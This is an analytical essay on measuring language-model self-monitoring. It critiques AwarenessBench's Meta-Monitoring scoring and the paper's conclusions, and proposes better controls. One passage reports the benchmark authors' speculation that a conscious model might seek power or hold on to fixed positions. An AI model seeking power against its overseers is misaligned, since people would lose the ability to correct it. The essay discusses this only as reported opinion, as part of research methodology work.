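Even when asked a precise question, a model may report what the surrounding text leads it to expect. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with reports about a model's own state. The idea is that an accurate report should stay the same when the surrounding words change but the model's situation doesn't.

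In the experiment, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. With every action, the model had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some sessions, it could also use a tool that supposedly cleared its internal processing state and restored it to a baseline. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control sessions, the extra tool only reported that the system was working. Each model did ten sessions of each kind.

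After a model used the supposed reset, its strain rating fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the job was still impossible. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, which gave low ratings to begin with, to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The neutral tool had smaller effects, from no change for Opus 4.5 to a drop of 0.57 for Grok 4. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools was small enough to be due to chance.

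The models chose when to use the tools, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. The reset tool's description recommended it for moments of elevated strain, so models may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway. Szeider argues that the neutral tool controls for this, but the neutral tool's description didn't recommend using it at such moments.

Comparing whole sessions avoids the problem. Grok 4's ratings rose by 2.78 points between the first ten actions and those after the fortieth in the control sessions, but by only 1.26 in sessions with the reset tool. The rise was smaller with the reset tool for all four models, though the difference was slight for Gemini (0.62 with the tool and 0.75 in the control sessions).

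In further sessions, Szeider tested the tool's description separately from the message it returned. The soothing description reproduced the effect even when the message was neutral. Szeider also told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the job. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool. Opus stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

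The models may have written whatever fitted the story of a successful reset, or the description may have changed something in their processing that they then reported accurately, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. Szeider points out that the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but that either way the ratings are a poor guide to how the job is going.

A list of conditions differs from a report of strain because it concerns specific statements that the model can reread, whereas nobody has correct answers to check a report of strain against. The experiment also varied a tool's description, not the wording of the question. It therefore doesn't show that lists of conditions are equally easy to shift, but it gives testers a good reason to check.

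To check whether a remark can change the model's report, the tester saves a finished solution and, in two copies of the conversation, uses the same question to ask the model to list the conditions it used. In one copy, the question follows a sentence remarking that problems like this usually contain many distractors, and in the other it follows a neutral sentence of similar length. If the lists differ by more than repeated asking would explain, the remark has changed the report. The placebo interpretation doesn't apply here, because the remark came after the answer and so can't have changed which conditions led to it.

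## Scoring the list

To score a list, the tester compares the reported set, R, with the needed set, G. A list can go wrong by including a useless condition or by leaving out a needed one, and there is a standard measure for each kind of mistake. Precision is the share of the reported conditions that are in the key. Recall is the share of the conditions in the key that the model reported. If |G∩R| is the number of conditions in both sets, then:

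precision = |G∩R| / |R|

recall = |G∩R| / |G|

AwarenessBench combines the two into a score called F1, which is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers. It simplifies to:

F1 = 2|G∩R| / (|G| + |R|)

Li and colleagues calculate F1 for each problem the model solved correctly, then average the scores. A stricter alternative is exact match, which is 1 if the list is identical to the key and 0 otherwise.

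The table applies all four measures to the five-condition problem, where G is 1, 3 and 5.

| Reported list | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.857 | 0 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2, 5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0 |

The accurate report in the last row, from the model that multiplied D by 4, scores far below the list of all five conditions, even though that list contains no information about what the model did.

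Leaving out a needed condition lowers F1 slightly more than adding a useless one. If a list is otherwise perfect and g conditions are needed, one omission lowers F1 by 1/(2g−1) and one addition lowers it by 1/(2g+1). Both penalties shrink as g grows. Naming one useless condition lowers F1 by 0.143 when three conditions are needed, but by only 0.059 when eight are needed. On long problems, a model can therefore name a useless condition, which is the mistake the test was designed to catch, and still score above 0.9.

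Exact match has the opposite weakness, because it gives a list with one mistake the same score as a list with ten. It also gets harder to achieve as the number of conditions grows. A model that classifies each condition correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right on 66% of eight-condition problems and 54% of twelve-condition ones. Yang and colleagues use a similar all-or-nothing score, path accuracy, for the written solution. A solution passes if it includes every needed quantity and no extraneous ones, even if the arithmetic is wrong.

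Averaging F1 problem by problem gives every problem the same weight. The tester could instead pool the conditions from all the problems and calculate F1 once, which gives long problems more weight. Suppose a model names one of the two needed conditions in one problem and all ten in another, and no useless ones in either. Its average F1 is 0.83, but its pooled F1 is 0.96. Published scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

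The tester also needs a rule for malformed lists. Li and colleagues left two special-purpose models out of their results because the models often didn't follow instructions. One of them, Centaur, which is trained on data from psychology experiments, answered a question with three options by reciting the alphabet more than once. If a model recited condition numbers in the same way, the tester could count each number once and mark any number that matches no condition as wrong. An empty list should score 0. Discarding such lists would raise the average of any model that often produces them.

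### Listing every condition

A model that lists every condition always has a recall of 1. If a problem has n conditions and needs g of them, the list contains n conditions, of which g are in the key, so:

F1 = 2g / (g + n)

With four needed conditions out of ten, this is 0.571. With eight out of ten, it is 0.889.

No strategy that ignores the content of the problem has a higher expected F1 than listing every condition, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Suppose g of a problem's n conditions are needed and a model picks c conditions at random. On average, cg/n of its picks will be needed, so its expected F1 is 2cg/n divided by g + c, which rises with c. With four needed conditions out of ten, the expected score is 0.16 for one random pick, 0.44 for five and 0.57 for all ten.

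Lipton and colleagues were concerned with programs that tag medical articles, choosing from 26,853 subject labels. Most labels apply to few articles, so a program that assigns a rare label to every article gets an F1 near 0 for that label. They also show that the F1 from assigning a label to everything approaches 1 when most items are positive, as most conditions are in a problem with only a few distractors.

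F1 encourages overinclusion even when a model has some information about which items are correct. If its probability estimates are accurate, the best strategy is to include every item whose probability of being correct is at least half the highest F1 it can achieve. This threshold is never above 50%. For example, if the highest achievable F1 is about two thirds, a model should list any condition with at least a one-in-three chance of being needed, including some it considers probably unnecessary. A model that habitually lists anything that might be relevant can benefit in the same way, even if it doesn't know how it will be scored.

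Li and colleagues give a random baseline of 16.9% but don't explain how they calculated it. It may be the expected score for naming one condition at random, which is between 16% and 18% when there are ten conditions and at least four are needed. Deciding by coin toss whether to include each condition would score about 43% when four of the ten are needed.

The 16.9% baseline is too low. With eight to twelve conditions, listing all of them scores higher than that whenever at least two are needed. The lowest such score is 28.6%, when two of twelve are needed.

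How much higher the bar should be depends on the number of needed conditions, which Li and colleagues don't report. If their medium difficulty matches Yang and colleagues' and each solution step corresponds to one condition, listing every condition would score between about 77% (five needed out of eight) and 96% (eleven out of twelve). But their sample problem about backpacks appears to need only two of its eight conditions, which would lower the score to 40%. Anyone with the 200 problems and their answer keys could calculate the actual score in a few minutes.

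The choice of baseline can greatly change how good a result looks. Li and colleagues calculate a "normalized gain" by subtracting the random baseline from a score and dividing by the difference between 100 and the baseline. A model that scores 60 has a normalized gain of 52% over their baseline. If every problem had ten conditions and needed four of them, the same score would be a gain of only 7% over listing every condition. If every problem needed eight, the score would be far below what a model would get by listing them all.

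The simplest remedy is to print the list-everything score beside each model's result. The tester should calculate it for each model using only the problems that model solved, because different models may solve problems with different shares of needed conditions. Exact match is a useful second check, because listing everything always scores 0 on any problem with a useless condition.

Another check is to compute F1 in reverse, with the useless conditions as the key and the conditions the model left out as its list. The original F1 doesn't count useless conditions that the model correctly leaves out, so the reversed score can be very different. A model that lists every condition leaves nothing out, so its reversed score is 0.

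### Why one number isn't enough

Two models can get the same F1 by making opposite errors. If a problem has ten conditions and needs six of them, one model might list all six plus three of the four useless ones, which gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. Another might list only four of the needed conditions, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and the same F1. The first model barely separated the useless conditions from the needed ones, and listing all ten would have given an F1 of 0.75. The second excluded every useless condition but missed a third of the needed ones.

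Someone using the list to check an answer wastes a little time on an extra condition, but if a condition is missing, they may overlook the number that was wrong. *AwarenessBench* reports one score for the task, so a reader can't tell which mistake a model tends to make.

*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) argues that F1 is rarely the best compromise between precision and recall for ranking. If a tester publishes the two separately, readers can decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

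Precision depends on the mix of conditions as well as on the model. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) illustrates this by removing a random half of the positive examples from a dataset. Precision falls, even though recall and the false positive rate (the share of negative examples that the classifier wrongly marks as positive) stay the same.

Comparing F1 across sets of problems with different proportions of useless conditions is misleading. Suppose a model always lists every needed condition and one in four of the useless ones. On a problem with eight needed and four useless conditions, its precision is 0.89 and its F1 is 0.94. On a problem with four of each, its precision is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89, although it is just as good at telling needed conditions from useless ones.

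The false positive rate avoids this problem. It is the share of the useless conditions that the model lists, which is one in four in both cases. It is also easy to understand and directly measures what the useless conditions are there to test.

If a single number is unavoidable, *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* gives a version of F1 that doesn't depend on the proportion of conditions that are needed. It is twice the recall, divided by the sum of the recall, the false positive rate and 1. Listing every condition makes all three terms equal to 1 and so scores two thirds, which gives every set of problems the same baseline.

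### Scoring only the problems a model solved

Li and colleagues have a good reason to leave out problems the model got wrong. A wrong answer often means that the model used the wrong conditions, and an accurate report of them would then not match the key. But each model is then scored on a different set of problems, and a stronger model's set will usually include more hard ones.

Suppose two models are equally good at reporting, and each would average an F1 of 0.9 on 100 easy problems and 0.6 on 100 hard ones. The weaker model solves only the easy problems, so its average over the problems it solves is 0.90. The stronger model solves all 200, so its average is 0.75. The stronger model looks worse at self-monitoring only because it is better at solving problems. This could contribute to Li and colleagues' finding that Meta-Monitoring scores tend to fall as models' overall scores rise.

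The bias can also favor the stronger model. If both models list every condition, the stronger one will score higher when the hard problems have a larger share of needed conditions. For example, if three of eight conditions are needed in the easy problems and ten of twelve in the hard ones, the weaker model would score 0.55 and the stronger one 0.73.

Giving a model 0 for each problem it gets wrong is a poor fix, because it counts failures to solve the problem as failures to report premises, which the filter was meant to prevent. In the original example, the weaker model's score would become 0.45 and the stronger model's would stay at 0.75.

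A better comparison of the two models uses only the problems that both solved. In the example, these are the 100 easy problems, and both models score 0.90. But this excludes hard problems, where differences in self-monitoring may be more likely to appear. With 18 models, there might also be few problems that all of them solved, because the weakest model limits the set. Comparing models in pairs keeps more of the data.

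The tester can also weight the results by difficulty, if each model has solved at least some problems at every level. Suppose the weaker model solves ten of the hard problems. Its plain average is 0.87, but giving the easy and hard groups equal weight lowers it to 0.75, the same as the stronger model's. This assumes the ten are typical of the hard group, but they are probably among its easier problems. Narrower difficulty groups reduce this error but leave fewer problems in each.

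Weighting needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the scores being compared. Li and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average score on it when they chose a smaller set of problems for their human participants. That was reasonable for picking a varied sample, but for Meta-Monitoring the average score measures how hard the conditions were to report rather than how hard the problem was to solve. The number of solution steps, which the generator already records, is a better basis for the groups.

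### How much could be chance?

A model's score on 200 problems estimates its average score on all the problems the generator could produce. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is the standard deviation of the per-problem scores divided by the square root of the number of problems. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the standard error is about 0.018 for 200 problems and 0.056 for 20. The true value should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time, so the margin is roughly 3.5 percentage points with 200 problems and 11 with 20.

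The standard deviation of 0.25 is an assumption, but F1 is always between 0 and 1, so the true value can't be much above 0.5. The standard error for 200 problems is therefore at most about 0.035. However, the sample includes only the problems the model solved. If it solved 100 of the 200, a standard deviation of 0.25 would give a standard error of 0.025 instead of 0.018.

Li and colleagues tested three groups of 12 people on 20 Meta-Monitoring problems, so each group could produce up to 240 scores. These scores aren't independent, because everyone in a group answered the same 20 problems. If those problems happened to be unusually easy, recruiting more people wouldn't help. If half the variance comes from differences between problems and the rest is independent noise, the standard error is 0.041, about two and a half times the 0.016 obtained by treating all 240 scores as independent.

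Statisticians call this clustering, and it also arises when a tester asks a model for its list several times on each problem. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analyzing evaluations, standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The paper handles clustering by resampling whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together, to see how much the result varies.

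Li and colleagues scored the models on both the full benchmark and the smaller set they had prepared for people, and the choice of problems made a difference. On the three metacognition tasks combined, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched on scored 47.1 on the full set and 57.4 on the smaller one. Fifteen of the 18 models did better on the smaller set, and the average gain across all 18 was 3.4 points, which suggests that the smaller set was somewhat easier. Comparisons between people and models should therefore use the models' scores on the smaller set.

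When two models answer the same problems, an easy set raises both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and reporting the standard error of the mean difference. With 200 shared problems and a standard deviation of 0.25 for each model, treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.025 for the difference. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paired calculation reduces it to 0.018. A gap of four percentage points would then be just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance, but it would not be large enough under the unpaired calculation.

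Comparing two models on the problems both solved makes this calculation possible and removes the bias from scoring them on different sets of problems. The tester can check the whole procedure by running one model twice and comparing the runs as if they came from different models. If the procedure often finds a significant difference, its error bars are too small.

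## What the published scores show

Li and colleagues ran the test on 18 models released between March 2024 and August 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 and OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS models. The paper appeared in July 2026, and by December the newest model it tested was more than 15 months old. Nobody seems to have published a replication, or scores for any model released in 2026.

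The paper shows each model's Meta-Monitoring score only in charts, but the text gives enough information to estimate Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It was the only model to score above 50 on all 15 of the benchmark's tasks, and it averaged 57.6 on the three metacognition tasks. Since the other two metacognition scores were above 50, its Meta-Monitoring score must have been between 50 and 73.

Li and colleagues also report in the text that the average model's normalized gain over the random baseline was between 22% and 46% for most tasks. Only two tasks had a higher gain, and neither was Meta-Monitoring. Meta-Monitoring's baseline is 16.9, so a gain in that range would mean an average score between 35 and 55.

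That is low for a question about a problem the model has just solved. How to interpret it depends on how many conditions the problems need, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose a typical problem needs eight of its ten conditions. A model that lists three of the eight and nothing else gets an F1 of 55, so the average model must have left out most of the conditions it needed. If a typical problem instead needs only two of its eight conditions, as the sample problem about backpacks appears to, a model that lists both and four useless ones gets 50. In that case, the average model must have listed many conditions it didn't need.

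Both are surprising, because the models can reread the problem. In the first case, the average model would have done far better by listing every condition, which scores 89. In the second, listing every condition scores 40, so the average model may have done little better. It is also possible that the models' lists were reasonable and the answer key was too narrow, for example because it left out conditions that a solver has to rule out.

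### The metacognition average

The benchmark's metacognition score is the average of Meta-Monitoring and two other tasks, Meta-Evaluation and Meta-Reporting. Anyone citing the paper as evidence about self-monitoring could easily quote this average by mistake, since it is the figure the paper tabulates.

Meta-Evaluation measures calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The model answers expert-level questions in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry and gives its confidence in each answer. The scorer sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 100%. A model that always says it is 90% confident but is right 40% of the time scores 50%. If its accuracy rises to 70% and it still always says 90%, its score rises to 80%,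 although it is no better at judging its own answers.

Meta-Reporting is a questionnaire designed for people. The model rates how often each of 18 statements applies to it, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). One statement is about recognizing and accepting one's limitations when dealing with problems. Li and colleagues treat higher ratings as evidence of better metacognition, so a model can improve its score by describing itself more favorably. Raising every rating by one point would add about 7 or 8 percentage points to the metacognition average, depending on how the ratings convert to percentages.

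The table gives each model's metacognition average on the full benchmark and on the smaller set of questions prepared for people. The last column is the overall score from the same table in the paper.

| Model | Metacognition, full set | Metacognition, smaller set | Overall, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 57.1 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
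| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6 | 56.2 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.8 | 60.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 49.0 | 42.3 |
| o4-mini | 52.2 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52.1 | 53.0 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.6 | 60.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 50.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 47.1 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.9 | 49.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.4 | 52.2 | 46.6 |
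| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45.1 | 43.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 47.6 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 41.1 | 48.7 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.9 | 29.2 | 38.4 |

Some of the rankings are strange. Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest Anthropic model tested, scored 7 points below Claude 3 Haiku, a small model released 17 months earlier. Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, beat GPT-5-Chat by 7 points. Without separate scores for each task, readers can't tell whether such gaps come from the lists of conditions, the confidence ratings or the questionnaire.

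The metacognition average also hides the result that most needs explaining, which is that Meta-Monitoring correlates negatively with the overall score in the table. Across the 18 models, the average correlates positively with the overall score, at 0.50. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the average makes up a quarter of the overall score. Its correlation with the average of the benchmark's other three parts (self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness) is 0.28.

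### How people compared

The human participants were 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, with average ages of 17, 23 and 28. Each received $70 for answering 153 questions, including 20 Meta-Monitoring problems, in up to five hours. Li and colleagues replaced five people whose response times or answer patterns looked abnormal.

Over the whole benchmark, the engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 on the same basis and the median model 57.9. The best model's lead of 0.1 over the engineers is far too small to show a real difference with samples of this size. The human averages include two tasks that the participants didn't take. All three people in a pilot study had answered every question in those tasks correctly, so Li and colleagues gave every group 100% on both.

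The paper's best-known claim about metacognition is that the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18.1%. This figure compares averages across the three tasks, so it doesn't show that people are better at listing conditions. People's high self-ratings on the questionnaire could account for the whole advantage. The questionnaire was written with human lives in mind; one statement, for example, concerns how age and life experience affect other people's thoughts and emotions.

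It also isn't clear whether the 18.1% difference is relative or in percentage points. The median model's metacognition average on the smaller set was 54.6. If the difference is relative, the lowest human group scored about 64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher. If it is in percentage points, that group scored about 73 and every model scored well below it.

The charts show how people scored on Meta-Monitoring, but the text gives only indirect evidence of this. Li and colleagues say that the median model outperformed people on just one task, guessing whether a text comes from a model's training, testing or ordinary use. If so, the median model didn't beat people at listing conditions. But they also say that it beat the best human group by 26.9% on social awareness, which consists of four other tasks. The two statements seem to conflict, so the first is weak evidence about Meta-Monitoring.

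The published scores don't show that one person is more consistent than one model. Li and colleagues conclude that people perform much more consistently than models, because the three human groups differed by an average of 9.4 points per task and the models by 45.3. But each human score is an average of 12 people, which smooths out individual differences, and there are only three human scores to compare with 18 model scores. If individuals varied as much as the models do, three averages of 12 people would typically differ by only about 6 points by chance.

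### Two sets of overall scores

The paper reports two different sets of overall scores, both of which are supposed to cover the full benchmark. The text gives scores from 45.8 to 66.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first, DeepSeek-R1 second at 64.2 and GPT-5-Thinking third at 63.6. The appendix table gives scores from 37.8 to 61.2, with DeepSeek-R1 a tenth of a point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main finding about Meta-Monitoring is a correlation with the overall score, so it matters which set the paper used.

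The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out the four tasks that people didn't take. Almost all of its self-awareness scores on the smaller set are whole multiples of 1/75. That fits a single task with 15 questions asked five times each, in which models say whether they know how to answer a question, but not an average of all four self-awareness tasks. The models beat the random baseline by the most on two of the four tasks that people didn't take, so leaving those out would lower the overall scores.

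This doesn't affect the metacognition averages, because people took all three of those tasks, but it does show that which model leads depends on which tasks are counted. The explanation also doesn't account for the 24.2-point gap that the text reports between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. That gap would give Qwen a score of 40.0, well below the stated minimum of 45.8, and the gap in the table is 17.0. Anyone repeating the correlation should recalculate the overall scores from the separate tasks.

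### Why would better models get lower scores?

On most of the benchmark's tasks, models with higher overall scores also do better, as expected. The two exceptions are Meta-Monitoring and Self-Image, which correlate negatively with the overall score. In Self-Image, a model gets the same personal question (its favorite ice cream flavor, for example) in ten separate conversations and is rewarded for giving the same answer. Meta-Monitoring also correlates negatively with most of the other individual tasks.

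Chance may partly explain the negative correlation between Meta-Monitoring and the overall score. With 18 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.47 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and this one is reported only as below zero. The models also aren't fully independent, since they include two versions of GPT-5 and the same Gemini model with thinking on and off. The negative correlations with other tasks add less support than they seem to, because scores on those tasks tend to rise and fall together. But Meta-Monitoring makes up a twelfth of the overall score, which pushes the correlation slightly upward, so its correlation with the rest of the benchmark must be slightly more negative than the reported one.

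Li and colleagues suggest that current training improves most abilities but leaves self-monitoring comparatively weak. That could explain why Meta-Monitoring scores fail to rise, but not why they would fall. Scores would fall only if training damaged the skill or the test penalized something that better models do. The wider research doesn't settle which is more likely. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that some studies find behavior resembling metacognition, while others find that models are still far from making useful judgments of their own confidence.

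The simplest alternative explanation is that stronger models solve more of the hard problems and so are scored on harder lists. If so, the negative correlation should disappear on problems that all the compared models solved. Testing this requires each model's answer and list for each of the 200 problems.

Differences in how many conditions the models list could produce the same pattern in two ways. If most conditions in the problems are needed, a weak model that copies out all of them scores high, and a stronger one that picks out a few key conditions scores lower. If few are needed, models that list too many score lower, and stronger models may do this more often because they check more of the problem. Precision and recall for each model would show which of these happened, if either did.

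Unstated totals give stronger models a reason to list more conditions. In the backpack problem, a careful model may list the conditions it had to rule out and lose points for them, while a less careful one may list only the numbers it used and match the key. If this explanation is right, the negative correlation should be concentrated in problems with unstated totals, and should weaken or vanish in problems where every quantity in the solution has its own sentence. The generator's records are enough to sort the problems into these two kinds.

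Hidden reasoning could also affect the scores, because the models with the highest overall scores mostly reason at length before they answer. If the software deleted that reasoning before asking for the list, these models may have had to work out the conditions again, while models that wrote their whole solution in the reply could copy them. If the reasoning remained visible, a truthful model may have listed useless conditions it had tried along the way and lost points for them.

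Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off. Its metacognition average was 6 points higher with thinking on, and GPT-5-Thinking's was 11 points higher than GPT-5-Chat's. If the thinking versions scored lower on Meta-Monitoring despite their higher averages, a likely cause would be the extended reasoning or its removal from the conversation. The charts contain the scores needed for this comparison. To find out whether the removal itself matters, a tester would have to run the same model twice, once with its reasoning left in the conversation and once without.

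These explanations can all be true at once, and if they are, less of the negative correlation would be due to a real decline in self-monitoring. Even if the correlation remained after every check, it would show only that better models' lists agree less with the answer key. To show that better models are worse at tracking their own reasoning, a tester would have to compare each list with the premises that model actually used.

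### Using the score as a warning sign

Li and colleagues recommend that developers watch Meta-Monitoring and Self-Image as "sentinel" indicators in safety reviews, but they don't say what change should cause concern. Their reasoning seems to be that ordinary training doesn't raise these two scores, so a marked rise would suggest a model had acquired an ability its developers hadn't aimed for.

Li and colleagues also advise against training models specifically to do better on the two tasks, for both moral and safety reasons. If a model became highly aware or even conscious, they argue, training it, copying it and shutting it down would raise questions about consent and compensation. They also think a conscious model might be more inclined to seek power or hold on to fixed positions. They consider it safer to improve other abilities without giving models a lasting picture of themselves or human-level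 metacognition. If researchers train models on the tasks anyway, they want the work kept small, time-limited and on secure computers, with none of the resulting models released.

One objection to this advice is that metacognition has benefits. Liu and colleagues argue that models which monitor themselves well could catch their own errors, flag questions they can't answer and help people decide when to trust an answer. Their example is a medical system that reports uncertainty when the evidence conflicts, so that a doctor reviews the case. They also suggest that people might one day learn about a model's goals and reasoning by asking it, which would itself improve safety. *AI Awareness* (2025), an earlier review by some of the AwarenessBench researchers, is more balanced than the advice and describes awareness as able to improve reasoning and safety but also to create risks.

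The advice also treats two very different abilities as one. A model could learn to report accurately which conditions it used in an arithmetic problem without acquiring personal preferences or a lasting sense of self. The worry about consciousness may apply to training for Self-Image, but the paper gives little reason to extend it to reports of this kind.

The score has practical problems as a warning sign. It could rise without cause for alarm, because a new model has seen similar problems in training or has started listing more conditions on problems where most are needed. A model that became better at reporting its own detours could get a lower score, which would hide the change the score is supposed to detect. A developer using it should at least keep the problems and the wording fixed, and look at omissions and additions separately.

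A better argument against training on this score, unrelated to consciousness, is that it would teach a model to give the list of premises a reader expects. A list scores well if it matches the correct solution, however the model got its answer. Training a model to report accurately would require a different answer key, based on each model's reasoning on each problem.

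## Is the model reporting its reasoning or analysing the problem again?

A model can get full marks on the list test without remembering anything about its own solution. In the five-condition problem, anyone can find the needed conditions by working backwards from C, the unknown. Only condition 5 defines C, and it does so in terms of B. Condition 3 defines B in terms of A, and condition 1 gives the value of A, so the needed conditions are 1, 3 and 5. This search takes no arithmetic, and a short program with no self-monitoring could do it.

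Scoring only correct answers makes it even harder to tell memory from fresh analysis. When only one set of conditions leads to the answer, a model that got there by sound reasoning must have used that set. It will list the same conditions whether it remembers using them or works out again which ones matter. The remembered and reworked lists should differ only if the model took a detour, made a mistake or got lucky, and excluding wrong answers removes most of the mistakes. Even if a wrong list is a sign of poor monitoring, as Li and colleagues assume, a right list isn't necessarily a sign of good monitoring.

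Suppose models that keep a record of their reasoning give the right list 95% of the time, and models without a record give it 92% of the time. A model with a record is then only 1.03 times as likely to give the right list as a model without one, so a right list is almost no evidence that a model has a record.

### Is the score still useful?

A defender of the test could reply that finding the needed conditions is a useful skill however the model does it, and that a low score still shows something went wrong.

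Working out which conditions a problem needs is a useful skill, because someone checking an answer against forty pages of evidence wants to know which pages matter. But a tester who wants to measure this skill should ask the model which conditions are needed, and should include the problems it got wrong. Analysing the problem again helps a reader least when the answer is wrong, because the new analysis leaves out any irrelevant condition that caused the error.

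A model can score high by either remembering its reasoning or analysing the problem again, so a low score suggests that it did neither well. The main exception is a model that used an unneeded condition and loses marks for accurately reporting it. Testers can exclude this case by looking only at runs in which the written solution uses exactly the needed conditions. If the model can still see that solution and lists a different set, it has failed at a task that requires only reading, or has misunderstood the question. The low average on AwarenessBench, apparently between 35 and 55, is therefore more informative than a high one would have been, although errors in the answer key or unclear wording could also explain it.

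### Four controls

To separate the two explanations, a tester needs situations in which they predict different results.

| Control | Prediction if the model uses fresh analysis | Prediction if the model monitors itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model that hasn't solved the problem which conditions are needed | It does as well as a model that has solved it | It does worse |
| Ask about another model's solution | The model is as accurate as it is about its own | It is less accurate than it is about its own |
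| Ask after a wrong answer that used a useless condition | The list leaves out the useless condition | The list includes it |
| Use a problem with two sufficient routes | The list is the same whichever route the model took | The list matches the route |

Asking a model that hasn't solved the problem is the easiest control to run, because it takes only one extra question per problem. If the model does as well in a new conversation as it did after solving the problem, self-monitoring isn't needed to explain the original score. If it does worse, self-monitoring still may not be the reason, because a model that has solved the problem has had longer to think and may be able to see its working. The tester should at least let the model reason for as long in the new conversation as it did originally.

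A tester who asks one model about another's solutions should have each model describe both its own solutions and the other's, because one model may simply be the better reader. Suppose model A scores 0.95 on its own solutions and 0.90 on model B's, while B scores 0.85 on A's and 0.80 on its own. A beats B by 0.10 on both sets, so its lead on its own solutions comes entirely from reading skill rather than self-knowledge.

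A second copy of the same model can serve as the outsider only if it receives the solution as quoted text. A language model's internal activity depends on its weights (the numbers set in training) and the text it has processed. A copy that receives exactly the same conversation therefore reproduces the original's internal activity and has the same information.

For the control with wrong answers, suppose that D is 7 in the five-condition problem and the model multiplies D by 4 to get 28. A model that analyses the problem again will name conditions 1, 3 and 5, whereas one that accurately remembers its reasoning will name 2 and 5. But if the model mistakes D for B whenever it reads the problem, it will name 2 and 5 either way. The tester should therefore keep only problems for which the model usually picks the needed conditions in a new conversation.

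An outsider who sees the wrong answer, 28, can also guess that it came from 4 times 7. The model's list is evidence of self-monitoring only if it is more accurate than that guess. Testers should also ask for the conditions the model used, even if it now thinks they were wrong. Otherwise, a model that notices its mistake may list the conditions it should have used.

### A problem with more than one route

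Consider this problem:

1. A is 3.
2. B is 2 more than A.
3. C is twice A.
4. B is 1 less than C.

What is B?

Conditions 1 and 2 give B = 3 + 2 = 5. Conditions 1, 3 and 4 give C = 6, so B is again 5. A solver can also find B without condition 1, because condition 2 makes B equal to A + 2, conditions 3 and 4 make it 2A − 1, and the two are equal only if A is 3. No condition appears in all three routes, so there is no single set of needed conditions to use as an answer key. We can't tell from the problem and the answer which conditions a particular solver used.

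GSM-DC doesn't produce problems like this, because it defines each quantity in exactly one sentence. But a tester can adapt its problems by adding a sentence that relates a quantity on the solution path to another known quantity, with numbers consistent with the rest of the problem.

A model that analyses the problem again will probably list conditions 1 and 2, which give the shortest route. Most solvers will also take that route, and then a correct list doesn't show whether the model reported its reasoning or analysed the problem again. The tester therefore needs problems for which the same model takes different routes in different runs, perhaps because the routes are equally long. Suppose it takes one route in 60 of 100 runs and another in 40. A model that always lists the more common route is right 60 times, and one that picks between the routes at random in the same proportions is right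 52 times on average. A score clearly above 60 would show that the lists depend on which route the model took in each run.

Even this wouldn't show self-monitoring if the model could read its route off its written solution, so the tester should have the model answer without writing any working, which should be possible for a problem this short. The tester can then find which route the model took by changing a condition so that the routes give different answers. None of the studies described below does this with a reasoning problem.

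### Privileged access as a criterion

Comparing a model with an outsider is a general test of self-knowledge because it checks whether the model has privileged access to its own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the everyday example of hunger, which people can recognize in themselves without observing their own behavior.

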